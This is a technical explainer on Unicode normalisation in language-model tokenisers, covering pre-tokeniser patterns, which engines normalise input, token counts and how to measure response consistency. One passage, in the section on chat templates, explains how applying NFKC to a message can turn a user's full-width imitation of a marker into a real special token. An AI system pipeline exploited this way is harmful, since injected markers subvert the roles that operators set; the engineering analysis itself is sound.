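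The pre-tokeniser can also lose text unless its pattern matches every character, a requirement noted in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025). In the code for DeepSeek V3 on docs.rs, the pattern ends with a rule that accepts any character so that it doesn't skip invisible formatting characters, according to a comment in the code.

Malformed input is another exception. Cook (2025), in *chatgpt tokens and unicode*, found that the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 maps all 2,048 surrogates, the code points U+D800 to U+DFFF, to token 5809. Surrogates are not characters and have a meaning only in pairs. The replacement character �, which programs use to mark unreadable text, has the same token. The proof still applies to well-formed text, which contains no lone surrogates.

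The second proof also needs an exact normaliser, one that merges all equivalent strings and no others. BERT's normaliser merges too many because it removes accents, which gives café and cafe the same tokens. *SentencePiece* (2018) describes a widely used Google tokeniser library that normalises text with a table of replacements, always applying the longest match. One entry replaces A, a circumflex and a grave accent with the single code point U+1EA6. If the table does not list an unusual combination of marks, the normaliser leaves it unchanged, so some equivalent strings can stay different. A normaliser with outdated Unicode tables has a similar problem with characters that Unicode added later.

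Testing whether a tokeniser is lossless requires text in more than one Unicode normalisation form. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) encoded and decoded the same sentences with 13 published tokenisers and checked whether any characters had disappeared. Eleven lost nothing, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the other two, Google's mT5 deleted two invisible joining characters, and Meta's NLLB-200 also deleted curly quotation marks and en dashes. But all the sentences were in NFC, so a tokeniser that converts its input to NFC would also have passed.

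### Models that read single bytes

Some language models use no merges and treat every byte as a token. Google's ByT5, for example, has a vocabulary of 259 tokens, according to *TokSuite*. The two spellings of café are still different inputs to such a model, one with five tokens and the other with six.

In a byte model, however, only the tokens for the changed letter differ. Both spellings of café begin with the same three tokens, for c, a and f. With merges, one accent can change the tokens of the whole word. In the example, one spelling becomes [259] and the other becomes [258, 101, 204, 129], with no tokens in common.

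### Limits on the number of tokens

A byte-level tokeniser starts with one unit for each byte, and every merge reduces the number of units by one. A string therefore cannot have more tokens than bytes. It also cannot have fewer tokens than chunks, because no merge can cross a chunk boundary. Regmi and colleagues prove this second limit and note that it holds for any vocabulary size and training text.

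For Korean, the number of bytes matters most. The syllable 한 is three bytes in its composed form (ED 95 9C) and nine in its decomposed form (E1 84 92 E1 85 A1 E1 86 AB). Without suitable merges, each byte is a separate token. With enough merges, either form can be a single token.

The training text determines which merges exist. *TokSuite* illustrates this with the misspelling "teh", which is more likely to have its own token if the tokeniser was trained on web text than on carefully edited text. The same applies to decomposed letters. Most text on the internet is already in NFC, and some developers, including those of the 204-language tokeniser, also convert their training text to NFC. A tokeniser trained on such text learns no merges for e and an acute accent, because NFC composes that pair into a single character. It can still learn merges for marks that NFC leaves separate, such as the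 tone mark in Yorùbá ọ́.

Equivalent strings can have different tokens even when they are the same length. The Arabic marks shadda and fatha are encoded as D9 91 D9 8E in one order and D9 8E D9 91 in the other. Both orders have four bytes, and the pre-tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o split them in the same places. By the proof, the two token sequences must still differ, but they may contain the same number of tokens.

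### How pre-tokenisers cut decomposed words

Most byte-level tokenisers split text with a *regular expression*, a notation for describing patterns of characters. In these patterns, `\p{L}` means any letter, `\p{N}` any number and `\p{M}` any combining mark, and a plus sign means "one or more". OpenAI publishes its patterns in a file, and Glama hosts a copy.

GPT-2's pattern for words is `\p{L}+`, with an optional space in front. Unicode does not classify combining marks as letters, so a word ends at its first mark. Another part of the pattern matches characters that are not letters, numbers or spaces, so each accent in the decomposed résumé becomes its own chunk. The composed résumé is one chunk, while the decomposed form is four: re, ◌́, sume and ◌́ (the dotted circle stands for a missing base letter).

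The pattern of cl100k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also matches a word as a run of letters, but it allows one other character in front, usually a space or an opening bracket but sometimes a combining mark. The first accent of the decomposed résumé is therefore grouped with the letters after it, although it belongs to the e before it. The three chunks are re, ◌́sume and ◌́. If a full stop follows the word, both patterns put the last accent in the same chunk as the full stop.

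The pattern of o200k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4o, includes `\p{M}` in its sets of word characters. It keeps the decomposed résumé whole.

Some words in capitals are an exception. The o200k_base pattern first tries to match a word that ends in a lower-case letter, a mark or a letter without case, and tries words in capitals only if that fails. In the decomposed ÉCOLE, the first attempt matches only the E and its accent, so the pattern splits the word into É and COLE. The composed ÉCOLE stays whole. The decomposed RÉSUMÉ also stays whole because it ends in a mark.

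The table gives the number of chunks for several equivalent spellings. Each spelling becomes at least as many tokens as it has chunks and at most as many as it has bytes.

| Word and spelling | Bytes | GPT-2 chunks | cl100k_base chunks | o200k_base chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| résumé, composed | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| résumé, decomposed | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Việt, composed | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Việt, ê with a separate dot below | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
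| Việt, decomposed | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 한, composed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 한, decomposed | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| बाढ़ ("flood"), with U+095D | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| बाढ़, with U+0922 U+093C | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A Korean word stays in one chunk under all three patterns, even when decomposed, because Unicode classifies jamo as letters. The decomposed form's extra tokens therefore come only from its extra bytes and from missing merges.

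The last row is the NFC spelling of the Hindi word, because NFC always separates this dot from its letter. Converting the text to NFC therefore adds a chunk in GPT-2 and cl100k_base, the opposite of what happens in French.

*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* calls the separation of letters from their marks a flaw in the GPT-2 and GPT-4 patterns. It proposes a pattern that keeps every mark with its base character, and describes this solution as reversible, unlike normalisation. The pattern keeps words whole, but a reversible tokeniser must still give the composed and decomposed é different tokens so that it can recover the original string.

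### Vowel signs that are cut even in NFC

In Hindi and many other South and Southeast Asian languages, writers attach most vowels to consonants as signs, which Unicode classifies as combining marks. *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models* (2024) notes that these signs are vowels rather than optional accents, and that they cannot stand alone. A pattern that matches only letters splits a Hindi word at every sign. NFC does not prevent this, because Unicode has no precomposed characters for a consonant with its vowel sign.

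Regmi and colleagues found the effect while building a tokeniser for Nepali, which uses the same script as Hindi. Their tokeniser produced about 4.4 tokens per word, and adding more Nepali to the training text did not change this. The word nepālī ("Nepali") has six code points, three of them vowel signs, and GPT-2's pattern puts each code point in its own chunk.

To measure the effect, they trained pairs of tokenisers on the same text with the same settings, except that one tokeniser's pattern admitted only letters and the other's also admitted marks. Both received text in NFC, so only the tokeniser varied. For Nepali, the letters-only tokeniser used 4.78 tokens per word, close to the minimum of 4.67 set by its chunks, while the tokeniser that admitted marks used 1.58. For Hindi, the figures were 3.36 and 1.32.

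They also varied the share of Nepali in the training text from 5 to 95 per cent, which changed the letters-only figure by 1.7 per cent and the other by 33.9 per cent. By the same reasoning, the decomposed résumé would still take at least four tokens in a tokeniser with GPT-2's pattern, however much decomposed French was added to the training text.

The study found no such effect for Latin script, where both patterns produced the same chunks. This result also depends on NFC, which leaves few combining marks in the Latin text tested. The study did find a similar problem in Arabic and Hebrew, but it hardly affects modern prose, which omits most vowel marks. With the marks restored in a sample sentence, the letters-only pattern produced 6.50 times as many chunks in Arabic and 6.14 times as many in Hebrew. Decomposed French and Vietnamese are affected for the same reason.

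Letters-only patterns are still common. Regmi and colleagues found them in 63.3 per cent of 1,345 popular text-generation repositories on Hugging Face, and those repositories accounted for 72.5 per cent of downloads. Many developers may not have chosen the pattern deliberately, since Hugging Face's byte-level pre-tokeniser applies GPT-2's pattern unless they turn it off. The pattern can also differ within a model family, as Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B has a letters-only pattern while its newer Qwen3.5-9B also matches marks.

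### Token counts in real tokenisers

Published token counts mostly describe composed text. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of the burden tokenisation places on speakers of African languages, converts all text to NFC before counting, as Regmi and colleagues do. Such counts don't show how many tokens decomposed text needs, but they can be compared with the lower and upper limits set by its chunks and bytes.

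*Tokenizer is so high in Vietnamese*, a post by Ky on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the token IDs of the Vietnamese word Một ("one") as 337, 157, 119, 247 and 83. The middle three stand for the three bytes of ộ, so this tokeniser had no merge for the letter. The decomposed spelling has seven bytes, for M, o, two marks and t. GPT-2's pattern splits it into three chunks, so it would take between three and seven tokens, possibly fewer than the composed spelling's five. For instance, it takes four if the vocabulary has a token for "Mo" and one for each of the two marks. Decomposed text often takes more tokens than composed text, but not always.

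Korean text takes fewer tokens in later tokenisers, which have more Korean merges. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), about the Korean model HyperCLOVA, reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3 split the composed 한 into its three bytes. A reply to Park's *Need more efficient tokenizer for Korean*, another post on OpenAI's forum, puts cl100k_base at roughly one token per syllable. Han's *Token Analysis (AI/LLM)*, the documentation of a programming language with Korean keywords, gives two tokens for 함수 ("function") in GPT-4o's tokeniser. The word takes six bytes when composed and 15 when decomposed. Its decomposed form is still one chunk, so it could take from one to 15 tokens, depending on how many jamo merges the tokeniser has.

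Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base splits the nine code points of अग्निमीळे, the Sanskrit opening of the Rigveda, written here in the same script as Hindi, into 12 tokens. One token contains a vowel sign and the first two bytes of the next consonant, while the consonant's third byte is a separate token. The sign is grouped with the following letter because the pattern allows one non-letter in front of a word, as it does with the accent in résumé.

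For the French word résumé, the limits with GPT-2's tokeniser are one to eight tokens when the accents are composed and four to ten when they are decomposed. Gorman and Pinter used the tokeniser of Meta's LLaMA on a Spanish sentence and counted 63 tokens with composed accents and 62 with the accents removed. Removing the accents changed the text, so this comparison does not show how many tokens decomposing them would add.

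Inconsistent spelling may have only a small effect on the average number of tokens per word across a large collection of text. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) trained tokenisers for 17 languages on normalised and unnormalised text. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, BPE used 1.664 tokens per word with normalisation and 1.717 without it, a difference of 3 per cent. The normalisation included language-specific changes that go beyond canonical equivalence, so the share of the difference due to equivalent spellings is unknown. The average also includes words that normalisation leaves unchanged, so the difference could be much larger for a text that is decomposed throughout.

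### Cost and context length

Companies that provide language models over the internet commonly charge by the token, so two equivalent strings can have different prices. A Korean document of 6,000 syllables would be 6,000 tokens long at one token per syllable. In the worst case, where every syllable has a final consonant and the tokeniser has no merges for jamo, the decomposed version would be 54,000 tokens long. Even a few merges for jamo would reduce that number.

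A model also has a *context length*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, the two Hindi tokenisers that Regmi and colleagues trained would leave room for about 30,000 and 76,000 words. Similarly, a composed document may fit within the limit when its equivalent decomposed version does not. If the software cuts off the excess, the model receives less of the document, and its answer may change for that reason alone. Experimenters using long prompts therefore have to check that both versions fit.

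The number of tokens affects training too. Regmi and colleagues trained small language models with the two Nepali tokenisers on the same number of tokens. The model whose tokeniser admitted marks was trained on about three times as much text, and its error in predicting new Nepali text, measured in bits per byte, was 4.43 per cent lower. Its error was still slightly lower when the other model was trained for longer, on the same amount of text, but the researchers trained each model only once and consider this smaller gap too small to rely on by itself. All the text was in NFC, so the experiment measured the effect of longer token sequences, not a model's response to an unfamiliar spelling.

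## Which tokenisers normalise their input

Most widely used tokenisers do not apply Unicode normalisation. *TokSuite* lists the settings of 14 published tokenisers, and ten of them leave composed and decomposed letters unchanged. The table groups the 14 by normaliser and adds the newer tokenisers of Google's Gemma 4 and a model by the Indian company Sarvam.

| Unicode normalisation | Tokenisers | The two spellings of café |
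|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Tekken, BLOOM, Comma, multilingual BERT, ByT5 | Stay different |
| None (the normaliser replaces spaces) | Gemma 4, Sarvam | Stay different |
| NFC | Qwen 3, Aya | Both become composed |
| NFD | TokenMonster | Both become decomposed |
| NFKC | XGLM | Both become composed |

The last two entries without Unicode normalisation come from comments in *llama-vocab.cpp*, the tokeniser code of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on a user's own computer. The comments describe a normaliser that replaces each space with ▁, with no mention of a Unicode step.

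Altıntaş and Raffel give the same settings for six of the 14, namely GPT-2, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Aya and XGLM. Both also worked on *TokSuite*, so this is not an independent check. Alibaba's code for the original Qwen models provides separate evidence for Qwen, since it converts every text to NFC immediately before encoding it.

The entry for multilingual BERT applies only to a version that keeps capitals. According to the *Normalizers* page of Hugging Face's library documentation, the BERT normaliser strips accents by default when it lowercases text. Even without stripping accents, multilingual BERT's tokeniser changes text in other ways, such as reducing runs of spaces to one.

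Few tokenisers normalise Unicode, perhaps because developers have come to avoid altering text. Altıntaş and Raffel note that BERT and T5 merge consecutive spaces, which is harmless in prose but breaks Python code, where indentation matters. Later tokenisers do less of this preprocessing.

Developers also reuse tokenisers. Meta's OPT models, for example, use GPT-2's tokeniser, which has no normaliser. *From Bytes to Subwords* (Van der Goot, 2026) finds that three very similar designs dominate current models and that many tokenisers are exact duplicates. A short list of tokenisers can therefore cover many models.

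### Checking a particular tokeniser

A tokeniser's file may specify a normaliser that does not make canonically equivalent strings identical. Hugging Face's ByteLevel normaliser, for example, writes each byte as a visible character, using a scheme from GPT-2. The bytes of a composed é, C3 A9, become Ã©, and those of the combining acute accent, CC 81, become Ìģ, so the composed and decomposed spellings of café remain different. An NFC step placed after ByteLevel would act on the substitute characters and could not join the e to its accent.

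A tokeniser's name does not reliably indicate whether it normalises its input. *Tokenizer ablations*, a collection of 220 language models for comparing tokenisers, includes tokenisers with "gpt4o" or "claude" in their names that take only a pre-tokeniser pattern from OpenAI or Anthropic. The collection lists each tokeniser's normaliser separately, as read from the tokeniser's file.

The safest check is to run the normaliser on e followed by U+0301 and look at the output code points. A test for Qwen2 in Hugging Face's library does this because a developer could specify NFD followed by NFC, which has the same effect as NFC alone.

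Outsiders cannot check whether a model's input is normalised if the model runs only on its developer's servers. OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's tokeniser, but that does not show whether OpenAI's servers change a message before tokenising it. Neither *TokSuite* nor Altıntaş and Raffel report a normaliser for Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

If the company reports token counts, a user can test such a model by sending the same prompt in composed and decomposed form. If the counts differ, the company's system has not merged the two spellings. Equal counts do not show that it has, because two different lists of tokens can have the same length.

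### SentencePiece's replacement table

XGLM uses SentencePiece, which applies a version of NFKC by default. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 also use SentencePiece's conventions but do not normalise Unicode, so the library's name alone is not enough to tell which normaliser a model uses.

*SentencePiece* describes the rules as a table with a sequence of code points on the left of each row and its replacement on the right. Two rows in the paper's example are:

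| Input | Replacement |
|---|---|
| U+0041 U+0302 U+0300 (A, circumflex, grave) | U+1EA6 (Ầ) |
| U+0041 U+0302 U+0301 (A, circumflex, acute) | U+1EA4 (Ấ) |

The library compiles the table into an automaton, a structure that can search for all the rules at once. It then scans the text from left to right, applying the longest matching rule. Even if the table also had a rule for A and a circumflex, the library would convert the full sequence A, circumflex, grave into Ầ, rather than into Â followed by a separate grave accent.

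This method cannot fully reproduce NFKC, because a table of replacements can list only particular sequences, while Unicode's algorithm can sort any number of combining marks. In the Unicode Consortium's example, the four marks on a z can appear in 24 canonically equivalent orders. A table would need a row for each order, and more rows for the same marks on other letters. According to a footnote in the paper, SentencePiece does not handle the full reordering and implements only a subset of NFKC.

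Equivalent strings that the table does not cover keep different tokens, even though the normaliser is nominally NFKC. This is unlikely to happen with a decomposed é, which has only one mark and needs only one row in the table. It is more likely with letters that have several marks, such as an Arabic letter with a shadda and a vowel mark.

Developers can add rules to SentencePiece's default table, for example to lowercase text. SentencePiece stores the compiled rules in the model file, so later changes to the library's defaults do not affect existing models. This also avoids relying on an external NFKC function, whose output could change with the Unicode version.

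### From the user's message to the tokeniser

A message usually passes through several programs before it reaches the tokeniser. The application may combine letters and their accents into single characters, either deliberately or because a library does so. Clause C7 of the Unicode Standard allows this, so the application need not report the change.

The application then applies a *chat template*, which adds any standing instructions and puts the message between markers that show who is speaking. The template only assembles text, so the message keeps its Unicode form unless the template's author has added a normalisation step.

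Most of these markers are *special tokens*, each with its own ID. The tokeniser has to find them in the assembled text and keep the merges from splitting them. In Hugging Face's library, a setting determines whether the tokeniser looks for an added token in the original or the normalised text. By default, it looks for special tokens in the original. It then cuts the text at each one and normalises the pieces in between. llama.cpp also separates special tokens from ordinary text before it applies merges.

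An NFC normaliser therefore cannot join a letter to an accent on the other side of a marker. But within a piece, it normalises the template's text and the user's message together, which fixes most cases where joining two NFC strings produces one that is not in NFC. An engine without a normaliser leaves those strings unnormalised.

The order of these steps matters most with NFKC. If a user types an imitation of a marker in full-width characters, the tokeniser does not recognise it, because it searches for markers in the original text. But if the application applies NFKC to the message first, the imitation becomes a real marker, and the user has inserted a special token. Conversely, if a model's genuine markers contain a full-width character, an application that applies NFKC to the finished prompt will damage them.

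### Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp

An *inference engine* is a program that runs a trained model. Developers publish a model with its tokeniser files, but each engine reads those files in its own way, so two engines can give the same model different tokens for the same prompt.

Hugging Face's library applies whatever normaliser the tokeniser's file specifies.

llama.cpp has separate code for each type of tokeniser, and only some of it normalises Unicode:

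| Tokeniser type in llama.cpp | Unicode step before tokenisation |
|---|---|
| BPE, including Qwen, Llama 3 and GPT-4o | None |
| SentencePiece with BPE merges | None |
| SentencePiece with the Unigram method | The table from the model's file |
| WordPiece (the method BERT uses) | NFD |

llama.cpp's omission of Unicode normalisation makes no difference for Llama 3 or GPT-4o, which specify none, but it does for Qwen 3. Hugging Face's library converts the decomposed résumé to the composed form, which is a single chunk. llama.cpp passes the decomposed word to the pre-tokeniser unchanged. The Qwen 3 pattern, like GPT-4's, splits it into three chunks, so the model receives at least three tokens. Unless the application composes the text first, canonically equivalent prompts have different tokens in llama.cpp but the same tokens in Hugging Face's library.

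A Qwen model may handle such input worse than a model whose tokeniser never had a normaliser. If Alibaba also used the NFC step in training, the model's training input contained no examples of e followed by a separate acute accent. Llama 3's training input may have contained some, since its tokeniser would have kept any in the training text.

Text that most people would not consider decomposed is also affected. Altıntaş and Raffel point out that NFC can reorder the shadda and the kasra, an Arabic mark for a short i. Qwen 3 would therefore tokenise fully marked Arabic in its usual order differently in the two engines. The same would be true of Hindi text containing U+095D, the precomposed letter that NFC decomposes.

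Pre-tokenisers can also differ between engines. llama.cpp quotes OpenAI's GPT-4o pattern in a comment but uses an adapted version, in which every character of a word except an optional first one must be a letter. As written, the adapted pattern splits the decomposed résumé into three chunks, while OpenAI's keeps it whole. The adapted pattern also splits the Devanagari word nepālī into four chunks, even in NFC. llama.cpp uses the same pattern for MiniMax M2, a Chinese open-weight model, and a similar one for Mistral's Tekken. Its newer pattern for Tiny Aya allows combining marks within words. According to a comment above the BPE code, its simplified Unicode handling "most likely does not work 100% correctly".

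llama.cpp's pattern for Qwen3.5 includes combining marks, so the decomposed résumé stays in one chunk. Its tokens still differ from those of the composed word because llama.cpp does not normalise either of them. The release note *unicode,test* describes a hand-written routine for this pattern, which prevents crashes on long inputs, and a set of expected outputs for testing it.

llama.cpp has gradually added support for other normaliser settings. Its NFD step comes from iamlemec's *Improve BERT tokenization for accented characters and non-latin scripts* (2024), which introduced it to strip accents for BERT. The WordPiece code at first converted all text to lower case, whatever the model's file specified. llama-cpp-ex's *Changelog*, from a project that connects llama.cpp to the Elixir programming language, records a later update that reads the model's lower-case setting. Another release, *vocab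 : refactor normalizer flags into options struct, add strip_accents*, added a setting for accents. Neither entry mentions NFC.

llama.cpp's developers do aim to match Hugging Face. Their script *test-tokenizer-random.py* generates random text, tokenises it with both programs and compares the results. Users who need to know whether the engines agree on decomposed text can make the same comparison with strings of their own.

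### Other engines

Some engines rebuild the tokeniser from only a few of its parts, which can leave out the normaliser. The documentation for Keras' *Qwen3Tokenizer* lists a vocabulary, merges and special tokens as arguments. None of these specifies a normaliser, so the tokeniser applies NFC only if Keras' own code does so.

Similar mistakes happen with Hugging Face's files. *tokenicer*, a Python tool for loading them, fixed one in October 2026. When users loaded certain Llama 3-style models from a local folder, an older tokeniser class rebuilt the pipeline instead of using the one in the model's file, and every word lost the space in front of it. A program that ignores the file's pipeline could also drop an NFC step, which would be harder to notice because plain English text would not change.

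OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, converts Hugging Face tokenisers into its own format and includes ready-made tables for Unicode normalisation. Its developers regenerate these tables after updating SentencePiece. If the tables have the same limits as SentencePiece's own, OpenVINO will convert the two spellings of é to the same form but may not do this for letters with marks in an unusual order.

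An engine can confuse two tokens that the tokeniser keeps separate. *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, a bug report about an app written in Apple's Swift language, concerns two entries for # in Gemma's vocabulary, one of which also contains an invisible zero-width no-break space. The app could not find the text for one of the IDs and crashed. These two strings are not canonically equivalent, but canonically equivalent strings could cause a similar fault. Swift's == operator treats them as equal, so a program that uses token text as dictionary keys would keep only one of the two é tokens.

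### When the model's output becomes input

A normaliser changes only the text that goes into a model. The model generates token IDs, which a decoder turns back into text. llama.cpp's decoder outputs each token's text in turn. It can remove unwanted spaces, such as one before a full stop, but it does not compose or decompose letters.

SentencePiece guarantees that encoding normalised text and then decoding the result restores the normalised text. The guarantee covers only token sequences that the encoder produces, but a model can generate others, such as an e followed by a combining accent when its tokeniser applies NFC.

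This affects conversations, because an application usually sends the earlier messages back to the model at each turn. Suppose a model uses the small tokeniser from the worked example, with café as token 259, and generates 258, 101, 204 and 129. The application stores the decomposed café. At the next turn, the tokeniser encodes it as the same four tokens if it has no normaliser, but as 259 if it has an NFC normaliser. In the second case, the model receives a different sequence from the one it generated, although the conversation looks unchanged.

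Re-encoding can change the tokens even when the bytes stay the same. If the model generates "caf" and "é" as separate tokens, tokenisers with and without normalisation will both encode the stored word as the single token 259, which changes only the segmentation. A researcher who finds that a reply has different tokens at the next turn should therefore compare the stored bytes with the normalised text before attributing the change to the normaliser.

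Either change can also make an engine repeat calculations. Engines often store their calculations for the beginning of a conversation, but they can reuse them only up to the first token that differs.

A new message can also change the form of an earlier reply. If an application asks a model to continue text ending in "Viê", and the model's output begins with a combining dot below, an NFC tokeniser will compose the ê and the dot into ệ when the application sends the combined text back to the model.

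Normalisation also prevents a model from copying some text exactly. If a user gives a Qwen model a decomposed file name through Hugging Face's library, the model receives the composed name and will probably repeat it in that form. A program that compares file names byte by byte will then fail to find the file. A tokeniser that leaves the text unchanged preserves the information the model needs to reproduce the name.

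### How much training text is already in NFC

How often a model has seen decomposed letters depends on its training text as well as its tokeniser. The Unicode Consortium describes text outside NFC as rare, but an average over the whole web is a poor guide to any one language. English text in plain ASCII, which normalisation never changes, raises the overall share of text in NFC. If one character in 100 were outside ASCII, and a tenth of those were not in NFC, 99.9 per cent of all characters would still be unchanged by NFC normalisation.

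The share is probably lower for languages whose keyboards produce combining marks, such as Vietnamese, and for Arabic with its vowel marks. Even a small share of decomposed letters can add up in a large collection. If a training text contained a billion accented letters and one in 10,000 were decomposed, the model would see 100,000 decomposed letters. But they would be spread over many different words, so most words might appear in that form only a few times or never.

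Even if a tokeniser has no normaliser, a developer can convert the training data to NFC, which replaces every decomposed é with the single composed character. The language model then does not learn to read the decomposed form, and the tokeniser will not convert any decomposed text that users later send.

A tokeniser's normaliser has a similar effect on the training text if the developer uses it in training. SentencePiece, for example, normalises its training text before it learns any tokens. *TokSuite*'s 14 models were all trained on the same sources, about 40 per cent English and 15 per cent each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi by number of tokens. For the model with Qwen 3's tokeniser, every Italian é in the training text would have been in composed form, whatever the original page contained. For the one with TokenMonster's, none would have been composed. For a model with GPT-2's tokeniser,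 each é would have stayed in the form its page used.

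## What consistent behaviour means and how to measure it

A model can respond consistently to the composed and decomposed versions of a prompt in four senses, from strict to loose:

1. The two prompts have identical token sequences.
2. Every possible next token has the same probability after both prompts.
3. The two replies have identical text.
4. A judge gives both replies the same outcome, such as a correct answer or a refusal.

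The two spellings of the French question "Quelle est la capitale du Népal ?" ("What is the capital of Nepal?") fail the first standard in a tokeniser without a normaliser. They could still pass the second if each spelling of Népal had its own token and the two tokens had identical embeddings. Exact equality is unlikely, so a researcher has to decide how many decimal places must agree.

Suppose instead that "Katmandou" has a probability of 0.95 as the first token after the composed question and 0.90 after the decomposed one. This pair fails the second standard. But if the software always picks the most probable token, and that token is the same for both questions at every step, the replies are identical. If one reply is "Katmandou" and the other is "La capitale est Katmandou", the pair fails the third standard but passes the fourth, because both replies are correct.

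A reply may also copy the prompt's choice of code points. Researchers who compare replies should convert them to NFC first, or the two forms of é will count as different text.

Two sets of replies can have the same average score and still differ by all four standards. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compares two ways of serving identical prompts to a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The two replies contained different tokens for 83 of 200 maths problems. Only four answers changed between right and wrong, two in each direction, so the model solved a total of 180 problems each way.

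### Measuring differences in probability

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If P(t) is the probability of token t after the composed prompt and Q(t) its probability after the decomposed one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. KL is zero only if all the probabilities are the same. The table gives two invented examples in which "yes" and "no" are the only possible tokens:

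| | Composed: yes, no | Decomposed: yes, no | KL | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.037 | Yes both times |
| Prompt B | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.003 | Changes from yes to no |

For prompt A, the KL divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037. Prompt B has less than a tenth of that divergence, yet its answer changes because the two tokens were almost tied. KL also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping them gives 0.044 for prompt A, so researchers need to state which order they used.

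A simpler measure, *total variation*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0.10 for prompt A and 0.04 for prompt B. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. Felicio altered the models rather than the prompts, so this ratio may not hold for two spellings of a prompt. KL is harder to relate to changes in the top token because when a small disturbance doubles, the shift in the gap between the top two tokens also doubles, but KL roughly quadruples.

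After two replies diverge, their next-token probabilities are no longer comparable because they follow different text. To compare later positions, a researcher can append the same reply to both prompts and record the model's probabilities at each token of the reply.

### Why identical prompts can get different replies

Two prompts with the same bytes can still get different replies. One cause is sampling, since chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Researchers can also fix the random choices with a number called a seed. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed does not remove numerical differences in the probabilities.

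Numerical differences arise because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ evaluates to 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) evaluates to 0.1.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes changes in the order of addition to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but considers it incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same result each time. The company says the main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how its programs split up long sums. Batch size depends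 on how busy the server is, which users cannot control, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from one moment to the next.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

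Such splits happen where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one configuration, while on another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times in batches with other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, but roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

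Longer replies contain more near-ties, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues tested a DeepSeek reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a mathematics competition across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with a 32-bit one.

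Besides batching, servers can introduce numerical differences by reusing saved calculations when two requests begin the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this with requests sent one at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, but turning reuse on changed many replies. This could bias a comparison of two spellings, because a repeated prompt can reuse nearly all of its calculations, while a decomposed prompt sent after its composed version can usually reuse fewer.

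Engineers can remove the effect of batching with *batch-invariant* programs, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 replies were identical. The programs are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's output fell by 56 per cent when one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, and suggests that this may be why the method is mostly used for debugging and verification. *Detent* (November 2026) describes batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) notes that people still commonly and wrongly assume that temperature 0 gives reproducible output.

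### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the flip rate between two runs on the same bytes. If 3 per cent of prompts flip between two identical runs, a flip rate of 3 per cent between composed and decomposed prompts is no evidence that spelling matters.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, between 4.9 and 12.0 per cent of requests received more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1, between 12.6 and 23.6 per cent did.

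These rates are higher than the noise floor because five runs have more chances to disagree than two. Five runs make ten pairs. Four of those pairs disagree if one label differs from the other four, and eight disagree if the labels split two, two and one. The disagreement rate for two runs is therefore 0.4 to 0.8 times Larsen's rate. At temperature 0, that gives 2.0 to 3.9 per cent for the most stable model and 4.8 to 9.6 per cent for the least stable.

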